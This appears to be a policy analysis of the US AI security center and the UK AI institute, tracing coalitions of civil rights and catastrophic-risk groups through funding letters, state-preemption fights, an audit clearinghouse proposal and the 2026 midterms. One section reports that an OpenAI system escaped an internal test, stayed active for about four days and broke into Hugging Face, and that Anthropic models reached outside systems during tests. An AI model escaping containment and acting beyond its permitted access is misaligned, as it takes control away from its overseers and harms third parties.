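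Neither institute has a law of its own yet, but the American center has come closer to getting one. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation doesn't itself provide funds.

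Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, more than the UK institute gets, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also proposed removing a limit on the number of technical experts the center could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

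The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December, and it will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte was also drafting a larger package with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would give the center a legal basis, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. This appears to be the FRONTIER Act, which another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The unanimous vote in June suggests that there is little opposition to the center itself, but tying it to a fight over state laws could make its legal basis harder to pass.

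In Britain the debate is mostly about the institute's powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it a right to demand models would require legislation, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed in 2024. On 4 September 2026, before the access dispute became public, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements".

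Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but his measures did not include a right for the institute to test models. Burnham came closer in November. One of his four principles for an international agreement was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. For now, though, he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

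A British law would have helped less in 2026 than its supporters might expect. It would work well against a company that chose not to cooperate, since Britain could keep that company's products off the market. But in June the obstacle was an order from the American government, and a company given conflicting orders would probably obey its home government. A law might have made more difference in September, when the White House had only made a request, because a legal duty in Britain would have given a company a reason to decline.

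Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest two ways to make the institute less dependent on early access. It could help British firms that test AI become trusted suppliers, and it could lead research on neglected problems such as tracing what AI agents do. They acknowledge that helping these firms would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. Less than two years after ministers narrowed the remit, some of the institute's admirers therefore want to broaden it, though not to include bias.

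### Would a broader institute have survived?

The US center probably would have survived without the narrower remit. The people who threatened it in early 2025 also rewrote its duties, so if it had been running a programme on discrimination, they could have ended the programme and kept the center. They treated NIST's risk framework similarly, ordering the agency to revise it rather than withdraw it. The draft announcement of May 2025 also suggests that they wanted to keep the center's testing under either name.

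It is hard to rule out that the narrower remit helped the center survive early 2025. Many of its staff faced dismissal that February, and a center that had just published tests of racial bias would have been an obvious target and might have closed before anyone could rewrite its duties. But this argument covers only a few months in 2025, and the center's troubles in 2026 had other causes.

The new US administration could threaten the British institute's access but not its existence. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British shift as aligning with America's new priorities. If ministers hoped this would secure access, it may have worked for about 16 months, until the American order of June 2026. The European Union is a useful comparison because it regulates AI far more broadly and its law covers discrimination.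 Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later under the same order.

Britain received Mythos about two months before the EU was offered it, but was no better protected once Washington intervened. The narrower remit may have contributed to this head start, but the more likely reasons are the institute's technical skill and its work with Anthropic, which began before the renaming.

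A broader remit might even have left the US center with more independence. Officials can plausibly call almost any result about hacking or weapons too sensitive to publish, so a body that studies little else is easy to silence. They would find it much harder to justify suppressing a finding about discrimination on national security grounds.

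## Did the coalition break up, or move elsewhere?

The two camps mostly moved their joint work from the US center to laws regulating AI companies. Far fewer present-day-harms groups asked Congress to fund the center in 2026 than in 2024. But the number of companies asking fell even more sharply, and most of the decline came before "safety" was removed from the center's name. Some of the groups that dropped out soon campaigned with the other camp to protect state AI laws.

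If the narrower remits split the coalition, groups focused on present-day harms should have stopped supporting the institutes, and joint campaigns should have become rarer. If the coalition moved, the same groups should be supporting other measures together. Both could be partly true, since a civil rights group could give up on the center and still work with people who worry about bioweapons. The best evidence is who signed public letters, although signing takes little effort and a group may be missing only because nobody asked it to sign.

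### Who still asks Congress to support the center

The October 2024 letter asked Congress to write the center into law, and no letter on that subject from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a comparable list of signatories. The closest substitute is a yearly letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work, including the center. The version the Federation of American Scientists announced in April 2024 had 88 signatories. Public Knowledge (2025) published the next one, dated 15 May 2025, less than three weeks before Lutnick renamed the center. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the first one after the renaming, dated 21 April 2026.

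| Kind of signatory | April 2024, funding | October 2024, legal basis | May 2025, funding | April 2026, funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day-harms groups | 10 (11%) | 2 (3%) | 6 (25%) | 3 (12%) |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | 10 (11%) | 5 (8%) | 4 (17%) | 4 (15%) |
| Companies and trade bodies | 39 (44%) | 45 (68%) | 4 (17%) | 6 (23%) |
| Others | 29 (33%) | 14 (21%) | 10 (42%) | 13 (50%) |
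| Total | 88 | 66 | 24 | 26 |

The present-day-harms camp's share of signatures barely changed between the 2024 and 2026 funding letters, but its signatories fell from ten to three. The three were Public Knowledge, New America's Open Technology Institute, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights. The camp's 12% share in 2026 was higher than its 3% share in October 2024 mostly because the big companies were missing in 2026, so comparing the funding letters with each other is fairer.

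Most of the fall in signatories had happened by May 2025. The ACLU, Public Citizen and the Leadership Conference's civil rights and technology center had signed in 2024 but did not sign the May 2025 letter. The British renaming and NIST's new terms for its consortium came before that letter, so those groups could have been reacting to the turn away from bias. But Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dropped off the list at the same time, and they are unlikely to have left because NIST had stopped asking for research on fairness. The organisers may have put less effort into collecting names, or companies may have been reluctant to lobby a new administration for an office it was thinking of cutting.

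The changes in signatories between the second and third funding letters, a year apart, fit a split better. Four groups focused on present-day harms dropped out: the Center for Democracy & Technology, Accountable Tech, Design It For Us and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Only the Open Technology Institute came back. The housing alliance, which fights discrimination by landlords and lenders, had signed in May 2025, two months after NIST deleted "AI fairness" from the consortium's terms, so that deletion alone did not drive it away.

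The wording of the request may have mattered more. In 2025 the signatories described themselves as "organizations focused on a wide range of AI policy goals" and asked for $47.7 million in extra funding. In 2026 they asked Congress to help NIST and the center support American competitiveness "through the AI Action Plan and other Administration priorities", which includes an instruction for NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk framework. A fair housing group would have had trouble endorsing that plan, even if the group still wanted a government laboratory to test AI. But the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic also signed in 2025 and not in 2026, and neither is known for its work on discrimination.

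These lists are too small to support much more than that. One extra signature in 2026 would have changed a group's share by about four percentage points. The sorting is also debatable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) count as "others" because they work on both kinds of harm. The "UC Berkeley" that signed in 2026 may have been its Center for Human-Compatible AI, which belongs to the catastrophic-risk camp. The Center for AI Policy could not have signed in 2026 because it had closed.

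Support for giving the center a legal basis was even narrower. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, quotes five supporters of the Senate bill: two from the software industry and its think tanks, and one each from ARI, SeedAI (a policy group) and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, the House Science Committee Republicans' page for the House bill, lists two endorsers, SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council. Neither list includes a group focused on present-day harms. But politicians choose which endorsements to publish, and these groups had supplied only two of the 66 signatures in October 2024, so they had little support to withdraw.

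A letter from November 2024 suggests that a broader package of bills might have brought in more groups. SIIA (2024), the software industry association, published a request from 11 groups to pass several AI bills together, including the ones that would have made the center permanent. Another bill in the package covered the federal government's own use of AI, so people who cared little about frontier models also had something to support. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, a Catholic social justice lobby, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

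The center's sharpest critics have not turned against it either. In June 2026, a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from the center's name, AI Now and Data & Society signed a letter opposing a wider AI bill. The text that Check My Ads published as *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* lists giving the center the power to write rules on audits among the "legitimate proposals" that Congress should consider separately. Neither organisation had signed the 2024 funding letter, but both were now willing to see the center gain power over companies.

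### Nothing to count in Britain

No comparable British lists seem to exist. The government funds the UK institute from its own budget, so nobody organises a yearly letter to Parliament for it, and no bill to give it a legal basis has attracted a public list of supporters. The closest documents are the open letter and the communiqué from the time of the Bletchley summit, which both predate the renaming.

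This method therefore cannot test the claim that Kyle broke up a British coalition. The claim was already doubtful, because most of the camp focused on present-day harms had never supported the safety institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, its main supporter in that camp, objected to the narrower remit but did not call for the safety institute to close.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. It covered AI models and "automated decision systems", so it would have hurt both camps by blocking state laws on discriminatory hiring software as well as on frontier models.

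On 19 May, more than 100 organisations wrote to Congress to oppose it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists them all. Signatories from the present-day-harms camp include the Leadership Conference, Data & Society, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a well-known critic of talk about AI and extinction. ARI and Encode also signed.

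The Leadership Conference, Public Citizen and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, had backed NIST's funding in 2024 but did not sign the letter of 15 May 2025. Four days later all three signed the letter about state laws, as did ARI, which had signed both. They were evidently still working with people outside their camp, but cared more about state laws than about NIST's budget.

The signatories wrote that they would disagree about other parts of the bill, but "when it comes to this provision, we are united". They listed discrimination, biased medical decisions and chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, and later mentioned cyber-attacks and biological weapons. This is very close to what Stix and Maas meant by an incompletely theorized agreement.

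The opposition was less clearly an alliance of the two camps than its long list of signatories suggests. ARI and Encode work on both kinds of harm, and no group concerned mainly with catastrophe signed on 19 May. But the Future of Life Institute and the NAACP, a large American civil rights organisation, both joined the opposition before the Senate voted.

Child-safety groups did much of the organising. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, led a separate letter from 77 groups, together with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance (Common Sense Media, 2025). Encode, Common Sense and ARI also worked with Mothers Against Media Addiction on a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Its lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Children's safety suited a broad campaign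 because few politicians in either party want to be seen opposing it, and Encode's staff could raise it without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 at the beginning of July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The two camps don't deserve all the credit. By then, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also objected. Heritage defended "legitimate state efforts to curb Big Tech's worst abuses" in a statement included in the committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

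The campaign continued after the vote. When Congress considered adding a similar ban to a defence bill, more than 250 organisations signed a letter of protest, according to Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress*. Legislators left the ban out in December 2025. Supporters of a ban also organised. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argued for a temporary federal block, saying it would give companies consistent rules while Congress worked out a national approach.

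### When one camp is offered more

The two camps easily agreed to oppose a block on all state AI laws because it gave neither of them anything in return. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in June 2026, was more tempting. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to disclose more about their models, and the US center would have written rules for auditing them.

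Demand Progress organised a letter against the AI preemption bill from more than 130 groups, according to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. AI Now, Data & Society, Public Citizen and the Service Employees International Union signed. The Alliance for Secure AI, from the other camp, also signed, but ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not.

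The bill's supporters said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. Check My Ads and the other signatories replied that this distinction would not work in practice. If a state bans chatbots from helping with bioweapons, or lenders' algorithms from rejecting people because of their race, the developer has to change how it trains the model to comply. Companies could then sue, arguing that the state was regulating development. Even if a company's case was weak, a state attorney general with a small budget might not want to spend years fighting it.

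This argument applies to both kinds of harm, but the federal side of the bargain was mainly about frontier models. It offered very little to someone worried about biased lending, though someone worried about runaway AI might have thought it worth considering. ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute may have stayed away for that reason, or they may have been negotiating privately for a better bill. If they were ever tempted, they had changed their minds by September, when they were asking the Senate to keep strong state laws.

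The bill also threatened the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws for frontier developers. AI Now and Data & Society were therefore defending laws that deal mostly with the other camp's concerns. Their letter is better evidence of cooperation than a letter about children's chatbots would be, although they were also defending every other state AI law.

### The superintelligence statement

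The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was broad in a different way. The Future of Life Institute organised it and published the text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported building it.

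More than 50,000 people signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, among the signatories. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, has long warned about extinction from AI.

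The statement crossed the divide between left and right much more clearly than the divide between the camps. None of the signatories named in those two accounts leads a group that works on discrimination or surveillance. The requirement for public consent resembles the present-day-harms camp's demand that affected people have a say, but a ban on something nobody has built does little for a person whose benefits claim was rejected by an algorithm.

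Some people in that camp still thought such campaigns did damage. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, objected in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) to longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate today's choices, and to treating superintelligence as inevitable. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, and the writer Shoshana Zuboff repeatedly argued that year that stories about a superintelligent takeover distracted regulators from the economic power a few companies already had. This quarrel was older than the renamings and changed little after them, which suggests that they did not cause it.

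### After the break-ins

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public Citizen's letter to Congress that summer, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, summarised the public accounts. The system got out through a previously unknown software flaw, stayed active outside the test for about four days and took thousands of actions on the open internet. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for a week. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also reached outside organisations' systems during tests.

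These were fairly mild loss-of-control incidents, and people in the catastrophic-risk camp had spent years predicting them. Yet the first name on the letter was Public Citizen, a consumer group. The Black Voters Matter Fund, Common Cause and the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network signed, as did the Future of Life Institute, ARI and Encode. Another signatory was Humane Intelligence, the company of Rumman Chowdhury, whom the UK institute had once announced as a research director. Many of the others were local environmental groups with no previous connection to AI testing. The signatories asked for an investigation and stronger laws, because voluntary promises had not been enough.

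On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and five individuals sent the Senate a more specific request. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. They said the most advanced systems presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

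Consumer Reports and Public Citizen both signed the request containing that sentence. Two and a half years earlier, in March 2024, they had signed the letter that called the evidence for existential risk speculative. Groups often sign joint letters without agreeing with every line, but this was the request's central claim, and they had earlier made a point of disputing it. The break-ins are the obvious explanation for the change.

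| Campaign | Present-day-harms groups | Catastrophic-risk groups | Groups that work on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against the block on state laws, May 2025 | Leadership Conference, Data & Society, Public Citizen | None on the first list | ARI, Encode |
| Letter against the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | AI Now, Data & Society, Public Citizen | Alliance for Secure AI | None |
| Letter on the Hugging Face break-in, summer 2026 | Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Black Voters Matter Fund | Future of Life Institute, Alliance for Secure AI | ARI, Encode |
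| Letter on binding standards, September 2026 | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI | ARI, Encode |

The September signatories form a coalition across the two camps, but they include only part of the present-day-harms camp. Consumer, child-safety and good-government groups signed, while the ACLU, the Leadership Conference, AI Now and Data & Society did not. The letter does not mention discrimination. The two camps asked for tougher rules on roughly the same subjects that Kyle and Lutnick had kept.

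### The midterm elections

By the autumn the companies were a common opponent in the elections too. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reported in July that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily to stop state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.) In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that the committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

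Most of the Republicans the AI super PACs supported lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which opposed the super PACs and so had an interest in emphasizing their losses, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the result to voters' anger about data centers, which helped Democrats in several important races.

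Calling this an alliance between the camps would overstate it. People who object to a data center near their home may care about their electricity bill and have no opinion on discrimination or extinction. The clearest links between the camps at the time were in the September letter, whose individual signatories included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's law on frontier models. Common Cause and Issue One, which work on elections and political money, also signed.

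Two weeks after the vote, 26 members of the House announced a caucus on AI safety. Smalley (2026) counts seven Republicans among them in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The founders pointed to the break-ins and named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security as the dangers, but not bias. Members of Congress were apparently willing to use the word "safety" again, after both governments had dropped it in 2025.

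### What moved the coalition

The change of administration explains some of the decline in support for the center. Under Biden, a civil rights group could hope that NIST would do more about discrimination if it had more money, but under Trump the same money would go to an agency ordered to remove diversity from its guidance. This was a much better reason to stop lobbying for the agency than a change of name, although the two are hard to separate because the same officials did both.

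Industry lobbying explains where the joint work went better than Lutnick's changes to the center do. In October 2024 companies and catastrophic-risk groups were on the same side. That changed when parts of the industry backed an attempt to block state laws. From May 2025 both camps were trying to stop that attempt, and they would have had this reason to cooperate even if Lutnick had not changed the center.

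The break-ins came too late to have started this, since the big letter on state laws was sent 14 months before the attack on Hugging Face. But the break-ins changed the demand from leaving states alone to making companies submit to federal standards, and they made consumer groups more willing to talk about catastrophe. They also affected people outside both camps. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports a similar appeal from nearly half the states that September.

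The narrower remit probably had a small effect of its own, because it gave groups like the National Fair Housing Alliance less to gain from the center. That may explain three or four of the missing signatures. But the largest defections from the funding letter were by companies.

### What both camps still want from a tester

Publishing findings is a useful function of a testing body, whatever it tests. In September 2026, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release its voluntary framework for AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A group can't judge whether a test missed discrimination or sabotage without seeing what the test covered. Trump had just asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News, and his administration had not said how it would check whether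 they were doing it.

Incident reporting is another. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, asked Trump to seek cooperation with China on testing and on reporting incidents. In June the House Science Committee had approved a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, Roll Call reported. Such a system could collect reports of both an agent that escaped a test and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, depending on how the law defines an incident. If only security incidents count, the present-day-harms camp will have helped to win a system that excludes most of what the camp wants to report.

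Independence may be the easiest goal to agree on, because neither camp trusts the companies and both have now watched a White House rewrite the center's duties. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh try to design for independence in detail. They start from the fact that AI companies either test their own models or choose who does. Carmakers and drug companies can't do that, and public companies need outside accountants.

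They propose a federal clearinghouse that would oversee private auditing firms and accredit them against minimum standards. Fees from companies that opted in would fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would decide which firm audited which company. That last step is the important one, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and the reason mostly disappears if someone else assigns the work.

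They also argue against leaving the job to a government laboratory. In their view, two Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and given their expertise less weight. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a law is unclear, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies. They expect more partisan pressure on agencies, so they want Congress to put private auditors between politicians and the results. The center's recent history makes this worry easy to understand. But the clearinghouse might not escape the same pressure, since it would also be a federal body, and a president who disliked an auditor's findings could try to change the accreditation rules.

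The proposal suits both camps partly because of auditing's origins, which Garcia and Siegel Singh trace to older work on auditing algorithms, much of it about discrimination, and to newer research on what frontier models can do. An accredited firm could test both hiring tools and models' knowledge of pathogens, or firms could specialise.

Disagreement remains over whether these measures should be compulsory. The clearinghouse's fees would be voluntary, and so would the scheme in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which would offer companies a trusted label and more legal certainty if they submitted to licensed verifiers. The September letter asked for mandatory audits. If audits were voluntary, the public would learn most about the companies with the least to hide, and giving developers more legal certainty might make it harder for injured customers to sue.

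Whoever writes the minimum standards for auditors will also have to decide which subjects an audit must include. If the standards cover hacking and bioweapons but leave out discrimination, the camps will repeat their argument of February 2025, this time about a clearinghouse.
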